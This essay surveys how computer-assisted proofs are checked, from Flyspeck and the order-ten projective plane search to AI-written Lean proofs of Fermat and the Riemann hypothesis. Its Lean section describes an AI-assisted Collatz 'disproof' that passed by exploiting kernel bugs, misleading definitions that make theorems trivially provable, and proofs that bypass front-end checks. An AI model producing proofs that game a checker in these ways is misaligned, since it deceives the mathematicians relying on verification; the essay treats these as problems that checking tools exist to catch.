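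The formal proof follows the new version, so it does not certify the old one. Hales and colleagues state in the 2015 paper that they cannot claim the original text or programs are free of errors. They can report only what they found while preparing the new version.

The most serious mistake was in the text, where Hales assumed that certain regions in the proof's central estimate could be treated as simple polygons. His argument that this lost no generality was incomplete. The 2009 paper supplies the missing argument in about thirteen pages. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) counts this as the one major correction, alongside hundreds of small ones.

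The computer part came out better. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow formally checked the original list of tame graphs and found that it was complete, although no more than 2,771 of its 5,128 entries were distinct tame graphs. The project also uncovered a bug in the Java program, in a shortcut for handling symmetry. The original calculation had never run the faulty lines, so its output was correct, and the referees who had glanced at the program were right about its results partly by luck. The same bug caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs.

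### Did computation face a higher standard?

In *Opinion 112* (2010), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger accuses journals of hypocrisy. He writes that the *Annals* took years to accept Hales's paper because the editors did not trust computers, but only a couple of months to accept a paper by Daniel Biss that contained no computation and turned out to be wrong.

Biss claimed in 2003 that certain finite combinatorial objects have the same essential shape as Grassmannians, the spaces whose points are all the subspaces of a given dimension. Mnëv (2007), in *On D.K. Biss' papers*, found a mistake that "looks almost like a typo" but invalidates the main theorem. Biss had to show that a certain space can be shrunk continuously to a point. He covered it with an open piece that can be shrunk this way and a closed piece that has the same essential shape as the overlap between the two, and concluded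 that the whole space can be shrunk too. Mnëv's counterexample is a circle covered by an open arc and a closed arc that overlap at one end and only meet at the other. Both arcs and their overlap can be shrunk to a point, so Biss's reasoning would wrongly imply that the circle can be as well.

The journal looks somewhat slower in Zeilberger's account than in Mnëv's. In October 2010, Zeilberger wrote that someone had pointed out the error more than five years earlier and that the retraction took about four years. Mnëv says experts were discussing the problem privately in April 2006, and he published his own note in September 2007. *Homotopy equivalence of Grassmannians and MacPhersonians in rank 3* (2025), a paper on one case of the problem, cites a one-page erratum in the *Annals* from 2009. So the delay was probably two or three years, which is still long for a mistake that can be explained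 in a paragraph.

Zeilberger quotes MacPherson as replying that "mathematics is self-correcting". Biss's paper was corrected, but only because a specialist cared enough to look. Zeilberger doubts that anyone checks less prominent papers so carefully.

The editors' treatment of Hales is a better defense. They invited his paper, gave it far more referees than usual, and had already accepted a shorter computer-assisted proof in topology. Biss's paper was 24 pages long, while Hales's proof comprised 250 pages and three gigabytes of computer files, so deciding quickly on the first and slowly on the second is not by itself evidence of prejudice against computer-assisted proofs.

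The *Annals* had also been strict with a human proof of the conjecture. In the early 1990s its reviewers found difficulties in a paper by Wu-Yi Hsiang, who then took it elsewhere. The *International Journal of Mathematics* received it in November 1992 and published it by the end of 1993. Hales and others objected that some of its arguments were invalid, and most mathematicians do not accept the proof.

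Still, Zeilberger is right that referees often approve human arguments that nobody has checked in full. In *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, Riehl quotes the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky, who found mistakes in his own well-studied papers. Voevodsky said that when a trusted author writes a technical argument that resembles correct ones, it "is hardly ever checked in detail". Biss repeated his mistake in a paper for *Advances in Mathematics*, so two journals had accepted it.

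The *Annals* treated Hales's paper differently from ordinary papers, most clearly in planning to publish a warning note with it. His referees said exactly how much they had checked, and the editors proposed to tell readers. Referees of ordinary papers rarely have to say which steps they skipped. If the editors had disclosed the limits of refereeing for every paper, many others would have needed a note.

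Flyspeck gives Zeilberger some further support, because the serious gap was in the part that the referees could read and that, according to Rachel Thomas, they had checked successfully. The present policy still requires a full check only of the human part. This division of labor makes sense because people can follow an argument better than a log file, but it doesn't mean that the human part is now safer. The Kepler proof is also a single case, and its authors took unusual care to compare independent programs.

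Zeilberger also had a personal grievance, because the *Proceedings of the American Mathematical Society* had rejected a paper by him and his student Andrew Baxter that left the computational details to a website. The associate editor wrote that the journal accepted proofs that meet "traditionally accepted rigorous standards". Zeilberger offered $1,000 to the first person to find a serious error, and argued that the proof would become more rigorous the longer nobody claimed the money. An unclaimed prize is good evidence only if competent people have tried to win it. But seven years later the same society was advising authors to attach their code to the online version of a paper, which supports his complaint about the format.

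### What referees still do

When Flyspeck was complete, Hales told *New Scientist* that the technology cuts referees out of verification and that "their opinion about the correctness of the proof no longer matters."

The formal proof also went to referees. *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published it in 2017, and one anonymous referee repeated the entire verification, including the long calculation of the inequalities. Davenport notes in the 2018 panel report *Machine-Assisted Proofs* that refereeing still took three years, and adds that "formal" is not the same as "simple".

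Hales's remark is only about correctness, and he seems to be right about the individual steps of inference. Once a kernel has accepted every step, a referee's opinion adds almost nothing. But someone still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the Kepler conjecture and whether Hales translated the statement about tame graphs faithfully.

*Is the human referee becoming expendable in mathematics?*, a philosopher's reply to Hales, argues that mathematicians can disagree about whether a formal proof captures a particular informal one, and that no machine can settle this because one of the two proofs is informal. This matters for judging whether the 1998 proof was sound, but much less for judging whether the conjecture is true, since any correct proof would establish that.

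The reply also argues that a good proof should show why a theorem is true, which a program that checks inferences does not assess. Editors at the *Annals* also need people to judge whether a theorem is exceptionally important and whether readers will be able to follow the paper. MacPherson's complaint about the Kepler manuscript was partly about clarity, and a formal proof would not have made the manuscript clearer.

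Rewriting the proof also reduced much of the argument to one inequality about the balls near a central ball of radius 1. A ball that touches the central one counts as 1, and the count falls steadily to 0 as the distance between the centers grows from 2 to 2.52. The inequality is that these counts never add up to more than 12. Hales has used it to solve two other open problems in geometry, Bezdek's strong dodecahedral conjecture and Fejes Tóth's contact conjecture. A referee could recommend a paper for an idea like that, but HOL Light checks only whether the proof is correct.

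## How exhaustive computations go wrong and what catches the errors

An exhaustive computation can go wrong in four ways. People may reduce the problem to the wrong list of cases, so that even a complete search of the list misses something. The program may have a bug. The hardware may corrupt the results of a correct program. Or the computation may run correctly but answer a slightly different question from the one people care about. The Flyspeck project found errors of the first two kinds, a gap in Hales's reduction of the Kepler conjecture and a bug in the program that listed the cases.

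Running the same program again can expose a hardware fault, because random faults rarely recur in the same place, but it cannot expose a programming mistake, as Gonthier noted about the four-colour proof. A second program written by other people may expose the mistake, but not an error in a reduction that both programs share. Such checks matter even when programs reach the same conclusion, as three searches for a projective plane of order ten did despite disagreeing on intermediate numbers.

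### The projective plane of order ten

A projective plane is a collection of points and lines in which any two lines meet in exactly one point and any two points lie on exactly one line. A plane of order n has n² + n + 1 points and the same number of lines, with n + 1 points on each line. The plane of order two has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. Mathematicians can construct a plane for every order that is a power of a prime, such as 7, 8 or 9, and a theorem rules out order six. The theorem does not rule out order ten, where a plane would have 111 points and 111 lines.

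Bright (2026), in *Can We Trust the Machine?*, explains how mathematicians reduced the problem to one that computers could handle. They represented a hypothetical plane as a grid with a row for each line and a column for each point, writing 1 where the line contains the point and 0 elsewhere. Adding rows together, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, produces rows called codewords, and the weight of a codeword is the number of 1s in it. If wₖ is the number of codewords of weight k, a plane of order ten must satisfy

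w₁₉ = 141w₁₂ − 27w₁₅ + 7w₁₆ + 24,675.

Computer searches in the 1970s and 1980s ruled out codewords of weight 12, 15 and 16 in the code of a projective plane of order 10. Such a plane would therefore have exactly 24,675 codewords of weight 19, so showing that no codeword of that weight can exist would rule out the plane.

*The Non-Existence of Finite Projective Planes of Order 10* (Lam, Thiel and Swiercz, 1989) reports the search for codewords of weight 19, each of which picks out 19 points. Six lines contain five of these points each, 37 lines contain three, and 68 contain one. The six lines can be arranged in 66 essentially different ways, and theoretical arguments eliminated 21 of them. For the other 45, a program listed every way to add the 37 lines. This gave 639,624 starting grids, counting grids that differed only in the order of their rows and columns as one. The program tried to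 fill in the rest of the plane from each grid. The work took the equivalent of 800 days on a VAX-11/780 and about 2,000 hours on a CRAY-1A supercomputer, and no grid led to a plane.

The *Canadian Journal of Mathematics* received the paper in March 1989 and printed it the same year. The paper itself told readers not to regard the findings as a proof in the traditional sense and called them "experimental results", much as Tymoczko had described the four-colour proof ten years earlier. With the Kepler proof, it was the editors of the *Annals* who later considered attaching a warning.

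### Lam's estimate of undetected error

Lam and his coauthors considered programming errors by far the most common kind of error. They generated the 66 arrangements with two different programs and checked them by hand. They also wrote a simpler, slower version of the main program and ran both versions on a few grids. The counts matched at each stage. While listing the starting grids, they predicted how often each one should appear and compared the prediction with the actual count. They found no sign of an error, but did not estimate the probability that one remained. They hoped someone else would verify the result, and kept a careful log to make this easier.

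Lam's team estimated the risk from hardware errors. The CRAY-1A reportedly made about one undetected error per thousand hours, often by changing a bit at random, which could make the program skip part of the search. Lam writes in *Is This Really the End?* that he expected two or three such errors, so the proof was "almost guaranteed to contain several random errors". The team found one by chance. After a hardware failure, Nick Patterson, who looked after the program on the CRAY, reran the last 1,000 grids, and the counts for the final grid had changed.

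Lam and his coauthors argued that such errors were very unlikely to have hidden a plane, because the program could have found it from any of the plane's 24,675 codewords. Even if all of these led to the same starting grid, a random error would have to affect that one grid out of about half a million, and three errors would have only about six chances in a million of doing so. Other mathematicians had already shown that the plane could have no symmetries, so its codewords probably lead to at least two different grids, and errors would have to affect all of them to hide the plane.

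Half a million is slightly too high, since only 296,358 of the grids ran on the CRAY, but the smaller number barely affects the argument. More importantly, the argument covers only random errors. A bug that makes a program mishandle one grid will probably make it mishandle every similar grid.

### Different counts, same conclusion

In 2011 D. J. Roy repeated the search for a master's thesis at Carleton University, using about four years of processor time, and found no plane either. Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, then used a different method. They translated the problem into a long list of logical conditions on variables that can each be true or false. They gave the list to a SAT solver, a general-purpose program that either finds values satisfying every condition or shows that there are none. ("SAT" is short for "satisfiability".)

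They too found no plane, but in eight of the 45 cases their number of starting grids differed from Lam's.

| Case | Lam and colleagues, 1989 | Bright and colleagues, 2020 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7,397 | 7,059 | −338 |
| 12 | 10,966 | 10,635 | −331 |
| 16 | 5,958 | 8,040 | +2,082 |
| 23 | 8,033 | 7,971 | −62 |
| 39 | 1,010 | 505 | −505 |
| 56 | 1,554 | 794 | −760 |
| 58 | 4,329 | 4,188 | −141 |
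| 66 | 662 | 168 | −494 |
| All 45 cases | 639,624 | 639,075 | −549 |

The totals differ by less than a tenth of a percent, but only because larger errors nearly cancel out. The 1989 counts are too high by 2,631 grids across seven cases and too low by 2,082 in case 16, where about a quarter of the correct number are missing. Searching extra grids only wastes time, but a missing grid could have led to a plane. In case 39 the old count is exactly double the new one, which suggests that the program failed to recognize duplicates.

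Roy's total matches neither of the others. Bright also describes a more definite mistake in the 2011 search. Roy's results implied that a certain partial plane with 51 columns could not exist, but the SAT solver found it.

Programming errors seem the most likely explanation, since a few random faults would hardly produce such large differences in eight cases. But nobody can confirm this, because the code and data from both earlier searches were no longer available when Bright and colleagues looked into the discrepancies.

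The theorem held because the mistakes affected intermediate results, and the third search covered the grids that Lam might have missed. The solver could fill in selected columns for about 3 percent of the starting grids, which gave 24,882 partial solutions, but it showed that none extended to a complete plane.

Lam's argument about the 24,675 codewords offers some further reassurance, because his search could have missed a plane only if all of them led to a missing grid. However, his program sometimes skipped an arrangement because it led back to a case it had already searched. This shortcut is safe only if the earlier search was complete, so it removed some of the protection.

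Bright and colleagues also tested their own list of starting grids. Their method discards equivalent grids as it runs, and they proved that it loses nothing essential. As a second check, they applied every relevant symmetry to the grids they had kept, for a total of 56,157,420, and had the solver confirm that there were no others. This took about 150 times as long but did not depend on their proof.

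### Comparing chess tablebases

Chess programmers have found far fewer discrepancies. Ken Thompson computed 64 tables for six-piece endings without pawns, many for endings Lewis Stiller had already solved. In *Ken Thompson's 6-Man Tables* (2001), Tamplin and Haworth compared the main results and found them identical to or compatible with the available findings of Stiller and three other programmers. For example, Thompson's program reproduced Stiller's maximum of 223 moves for rook and bishop against two knights. Two programs with unrelated bugs would be unlikely to agree on such a number, but they could easily agree that no plane exists.

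Bourzutschky and colleagues later recomputed these endings, and their results matched the older ones with two kinds of exception. In two endings, including queen and knight against two rooks, the older maximum was one move higher. The longest win there ends with a forced capture by Black, which the programs counted differently. The other exception was an error in the published maximum for bishop and two knights against knight, which was given as 27 moves and should have been 28.

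They also checked that tables measuring depth in different ways agreed about which positions were won. They gave each file a digital fingerprint, which helped them recover almost all of the 0.6 terabytes at risk when a disk array crashed. Because their program was an extension of Eugene Nalimov's, agreement with his tables is weaker evidence than agreement with Thompson's or Stiller's.

Programs with no code in common can still share a convention. By convention, tablebases include some positions that could never arise in a game. Bourzutschky and colleagues mention one in which a player with two queens loses in one move to two knights. Both knights are giving check at once, which no legal move could bring about. The result is correct for that position but wrong as an account of what can happen in a real game. Comparing programs that use the same convention would not reveal this. Nalimov's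 tables differ from real games in a more important way because they ignore the fifty-move rule.

### Certificates and the Pythagorean triples

Lam waited 22 years for someone to write a second program. A SAT solver allows a more direct check because it can produce a certificate with its answer.

A well-known example is the problem of whether every positive whole number can be colored red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same color. If 3 and 5 are blue, for instance, 4 must be red. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proves that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. A computer can confirm the positive result in a second by checking one suitable coloring, but the negative result rules out more than 10²³⁰⁰ colorings.

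Lamb reports in *Maths proof smashes size record* that symmetries and other techniques left just under one trillion cases to check. Heule and colleagues divided the problem into a million parts, subdivided each part, and solved them all in about two days on 800 processors. They also found that once the color of one number is fixed, every coloring that works up to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 one color and 625 and 7,800 the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 can't be either color.

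The solver starts with two conditions for each triple: at least one of its numbers is red, and at least one is blue. It derives further conditions until it reaches a contradiction, and records each one in the certificate. A tiny invented example shows how a checker uses this record. Suppose two numbers, p and q, must satisfy four conditions:

- p is red or q is red.
- p is red or q is blue.
- p is blue or q is red.
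- p is blue or q is blue.

The certificate needs only the line "p is red". The checker tests this line by assuming that p is blue. The first condition then requires q to be red and the second requires it to be blue. This is impossible, so p must be red. With p red, the third condition requires q to be red and the fourth requires it to be blue, so no coloring works.

The checker tests each line without relying on how the solver found it, and rejects any line that fails. The actual format also allows steps that discard some solutions, as long as they never discard all of them. Heule and colleagues used such a step to fix the color of 2,520, since swapping red and blue throughout a solution gives another solution. The certificate also has to prove that the million parts together cover every coloring. Otherwise the checker could accept every part it was given while a missing part contained a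 solution.

The full certificate took up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can reconstruct it in about 13,000 processor-hours and verify it in another 16,000. Ronald Graham, who had offered $100 for a solution in the 1980s, gave Heule the check in May 2016, the month the paper appeared.

Checking a certificate may be no quicker than repeating the search. For Lam's problem, the certificates for weight 19 came to 110 tebibytes, and checking them took about 33,000 processor-hours, roughly twice as long as the main solving stage. But people no longer have to trust the solver. Unlike a rerun, a checker can catch bugs as well as random faults, and it is simple enough that people can prove it correct. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a formally verified checker that took 2,608 days of processor time to confirm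 all million parts of the Pythagorean proof and to confirm that they covered every case.

That result still depends on whether the solver received the right conditions. The conditions for the Pythagorean triples problem are easy to check because the program that writes them is only 19 lines long.

A tablebase contains much of the evidence needed to verify it. A checking program doesn't have to repeat the backward search. It can confirm that every won position has a move to a position that the opponent loses one step sooner, and it can test the lost and drawn positions in a similar way. Lam's search produced no comparable output that could be checked.

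Researchers have begun to produce certificates for other old searches. In 1992 Brendan McKay and Zhang Ke Min used a computer to show that any group of 28 people includes three mutual acquaintances or eight mutual strangers. Others had to trust their search until 2025, when Bright and three coauthors produced a 5.8-gibibyte certificate that takes six hours to check.

### What a second program is worth

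The value of checking a result with a second program depends on whether the two programs' errors are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each program has a 1 percent chance of giving a wrong answer because of an undetected error. If the errors are independent, the chance that both programs are wrong is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance that both programmers misread the problem in the same way, perhaps because they worked from the same description. To keep each program's total risk at 1 percent, its chance of a separate error must be about 0.5025 percent when there is no shared misreading. The probability that both are wrong is then

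0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005025² ≈ 0.005025,

or about one in 199. The shared misreading accounts for 99.5 percent of this risk.

| Check | Chance that the error survives |
|---|---|
| one program | 1 in 100 |
| two independent programs | 1 in 10,000 |
| two programs that may share the misreading | about 1 in 199 |
| three programs that may share the misreading | about 1 in 200 |
| two such programs, and a reader who catches nine misreadings in ten | about 1 in 1,900 |

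A third program barely reduces the risk of error if it may misread the problem the same way the first two did, but a careful reader of the problem statement reduces it almost tenfold. Even a perfect certificate would leave a 0.5 percent risk that the solver had solved a misread version of the problem.

A journal or federation should therefore first ask someone uninvolved in the work to compare the program's input with the original problem and check the reduction to cases. For the search itself, it should ask for a certificate and have it tested with a checker that the authors did not write. If a certificate is impractical, the next best check is a second program, written by people who start from the original problem and use a different method. They should compare intermediate counts as well as final answers, because the counts exposed the problems in the searches for a plane of order ten.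 The journal or federation should also make sure the code and data survive so that someone can investigate any disagreement.

The 2020 work on Lam's problem still relies on unverified scripts and on theoretical results without formal proofs, notably J. L. Carter's 1974 work on which codewords a plane must contain. A mistake in either could undermine the conclusion even though every certificate passed. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020), which covers an earlier part of the search, proposes deriving the solver's conditions formally from the definition of a projective plane. Eventually, Bright hopes, researchers will do this in a proof assistant such as Lean.

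## What it shows that a proof has been checked in Lean

Thomas Hales and his collaborators spent about twenty years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. That proof is 13 million lines of Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) gives these figures and calls formalization by AI a practical reality. Nobody will read 13 million lines, so mathematicians need to know exactly what it shows when Lean accepts a proof.

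In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, posted on November 12, 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about any proof checked in Lean. Lean's official manual, the Lean Language Reference, describes tests for most of the same problems. Its *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

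| Question | What can go wrong | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | a definition differs from what mathematicians mean | a person who reads the statement and its definitions |
| Does the code compile? | a step fails, or the code attacks the computer | a complete build in a sandbox |
| Does it prove that statement? | gaps, extra axioms or redefined terms | a list of axioms and a comparison with a trusted copy of the statement |
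| Is the proof valid? | a bug makes the kernel accept a false step | other kernels, preferably with no shared code |

### Is the formal statement right?

Lean checks that a proof follows from the definitions, whatever the definitions are. Suppose an AI writes these two lines:

```
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n
theorem one_is_prime : IsPrime 1 := fun d h => Or.inl (Nat.dvd_one.mp h)
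```

Suppose a Lean file defines a number as prime if its only divisors are 1 and itself. This definition is right for every number except 1, which mathematicians do not count as prime. With it, Lean can prove that there is a prime that divides every whole number, which is false in the usual sense of "prime". Any kernel will accept the proof because it is valid under the file's definition. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested three small files with misleading definitions, one of which makes 1 prime. All three passed Lean's kernel and a separate kernel written in Rust, and only a reader could catch the misleading definitions.

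Buzzard's example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false even though it compiles. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove, like the definition that counts 1 as prime, could go unnoticed because the proof would still succeed.

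An expert can spot either mistake in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the list of the building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some of these define the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked that part carefully. He thinks the proof by Axiom's system is itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the list, because a missing group would make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence against an overly narrow definition of "simple", which would leave fewer groups to classify.

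Buzzard also found that some of the Lean code OpenAI released with its mathematics papers in October 2026 does not state the paper's main theorem. This is true for around 38 of the 290 results that came with code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorems.

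Buzzard's total of 290 does not quite fit another figure in the same post, that around 45 percent of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with "some Lean code". The percentage may be a loose estimate, or the two figures may count slightly different things, since the percentage refers to papers and the total refers to theorems. The difference hardly affects his finding, because the 38 mismatches are 13 percent of 290 and 12 percent of 325. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, including three that OpenAI has retracted because of a sign error.

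Honest authors also claim more than their Lean files prove. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that a website applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

Mathematicians can learn to check statements in their own field fairly quickly. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to confirm that an AI had formalized his papers correctly, even though he thinks he was probably the worst student in the course.

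If its final statement is correct, a formal proof shows that the theorem is true, but it does not certify every step of the original argument. This was the case with the Kepler conjecture, and it is also the case with Fermat's Last Theorem. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare Claude's proof with the literature it follows. The final theorem matches the standard statement, but some intermediate results cover only special cases or use different definitions. He found no mathematical error in either the proof or the literature.

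### Does the code compile?

A proof has been checked only once Lean has processed it and everything it depends on. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he saw it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had isolated the code from the rest of his computer in a sandbox, because Lean code can run other commands as it compiles and could in theory delete his files.

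Lean's editor usually marks a successful proof with a pair of blue ticks beside the theorem. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows the ticks next to a nonsensical proof a few lines long. The proof exploits a bug, present in every stable version up to 4.33.1, in the function Lean uses to cut up text. The bug was outside the kernel's logic, but someone who looked only at the ticks would not have known that.

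A proof that compiles today may fail in a later version of Lean. Two of the 26 files in the Artificial Wasteland test no longer compiled under the newest release, so anyone repeating a check needs to know which version the author used.

### Does it prove that statement?

Authors can write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof. Lean warns them, but the blue ticks still appear beside any later theorem that relies on the unproved one. Lean records each `sorry` as an axiom, an assumption used without proof, so a command that lists a theorem's axioms reveals the gap.

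Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms. One makes logically equivalent statements equal, another lets a proof choose an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets a proof treat related objects as equal. If an AI adds a fourth axiom, it has proved the theorem only on the assumption that this axiom holds. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, accepted that an author might assume an earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but thought that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

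A term may also have changed its meaning. Lean lets users introduce new notation and run programs that write code, so a file can display a familiar theorem while Lean reads a different one. A tool called comparator detects this in several steps:

1. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file, which contains the statement without a proof and imports only trusted definitions.
2. Comparator builds the AI's code in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data, which cannot run commands.
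3. It confirms that the theorem and every definition it uses are identical to those in the challenge.
4. It checks the axioms and passes the exported proof to one or more kernels.

Comparator takes the challenge as given, so it would accept the proof that 1 is prime if the challenge contained the faulty definition of a prime.

### Is the proof valid?

According to the Collatz conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" with no gaps. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

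Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains how the bug worked in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. When the definition of one data type contains another, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If a parameter was not used in the original type's contents, it disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An author could supply a meaningless expression for that parameter and derive a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. Lean's front end would have caught the expression, but a program can bypass the front end and send a definition to the kernel. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix an hour after he reported it.

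Nanoda did check that parameter, but an older version accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug, which Bailey's project had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The disproof's hidden expression was designed to pass that version, so the disproof exploited both this bug and Lean's. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its author had ported that part of the official program, so checking the disproof with it would not have exposed the error.

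The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that comparator also failed to catch the Collatz bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three further soundness issues that the developers found with AI testing and fixed by September.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, questioned whether second kernels are worth the trouble. A system built on Robin Milner's design need not store complete proofs, but Lean stores them, partly so that other programs can recheck them. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compared stored proofs to towing a spare car that also fails to start when the first one breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that the original kernel had accepted.

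De Moura's post-mortem, published two days later, contains a partial answer. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for other bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all those he found. Nobody had used these bugs to publish a false theorem, so Paulson's historical point still holds, but a second kernel would have stopped anyone who tried. The Collatz disproof relied on two different bugs, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it.

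Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, wanted a kernel that people could trust without comparing it to others. Under his supervision, Claude wrote one called con-leche and proved that it can never accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) notes that this proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche but not in the Lean compiler that turns it into a working program. Breitner therefore had AI translate it into Rust as con-ron, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would be very unlikely to affect both versions.

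This reasoning is circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. A bug in the kernel could have let a false soundness proof through. But that would lead to a false theorem only if con-leche also contained a mistake and some later proof relied on it.

AI models have so far been more useful for finding kernel bugs than dangerous for exploiting them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

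### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, eight days after Buzzard's post, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code with almost no comments, and he published no conventional paper with it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026) lists the checks that Sutherland had run at MIT by that evening. Many other people soon repeated the work, which matters because Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming assistant.

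**The statement** was the easiest part to check, because Alpöge did not write it. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, already defined the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that if the zeta function ζ, which encodes the prime numbers, is zero at a complex number s other than 1 or a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains why Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis excludes 1. The zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977. David Loeffler's first formal version did not exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to Riemann's question. The value is not 0, so the exclusion makes no difference, but Lean's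 kernel would not have detected the problem if it had been.

All 175,187 source files compiled without errors. Sutherland confirmed that the Mathlib files the code used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The archive uses Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the bug that Ilunga exploited, so a successful build alone would not have shown that the proof was valid.

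The code proves that statement using only Lean's three standard axioms. Volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. The statement in that file matched the archive's theorem when checked with Comparator and with a separate comparison mode of con-leche.

**Several kernels accepted the proof.** Sutherland's results at 22:05 UTC on the day of the release were as follows.

| Check | Result | Time |
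|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, module by module | accepted all 175,187 | finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, development version, on the exported proof | accepted 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, module by module | accepted all, five of them on a second attempt | finished about 21:55 UTC |
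| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | declined | none |
| lean4lean, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | could not read the older library | none |
| Lean's default and hardened kernels, on the exported proof | still running | none |

The five modules that failed at first contain calculations that the kernel itself must carry out, much as Coq did for the four-color theorem. Lean4lean stopped at its default step limit and accepted the modules when Sutherland raised it. The supplied versions of con-leche and con-ron could not check the modules because they did not support one kind of data type in the proof. None of the three kernels found an invalid step in the proof, which is what a rejection would have meant.

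Some of Alpöge's code skips Lean's front-end checks, which had been the only safeguard against the Collatz bug in the official system. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) gives this as the reason for running several kernels. It reports that con-ron had also accepted the proof by the morning of November 22.

Maier also reports that Lean's default and hardened kernels had still not finished checking the exported proof that morning. This conflicts with the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement from the day before, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which lists the official kernel among the checkers that had processed the export. Someone may have finished a run that Maier did not know about, or the communities may have meant the module-by-module check. The conflict has little bearing on the proof's validity, because the official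 kernel had already accepted every module and the unfinished run was a second pass over the same material. Buzzard was still waiting for comparator to finish, while Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of "anything fishy" was approximately zero.

### What the communities certified

The joint statement certifies the classical Riemann hypothesis and goes through Buzzard's four questions. But the archive's main file contains five theorems. Two state the classical hypothesis, one in Mathlib's wording and the other in an equivalent form. The other three concern Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help describe how primes are distributed in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

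The kernels accepted these three theorems too, and con-leche matched all five against the challenge file. But for these three, the file repeats the wording in Alpöge's release, so the match shows only that he proved the statements he wrote. A number theorist still has to judge whether those statements correctly express the intended theorems.

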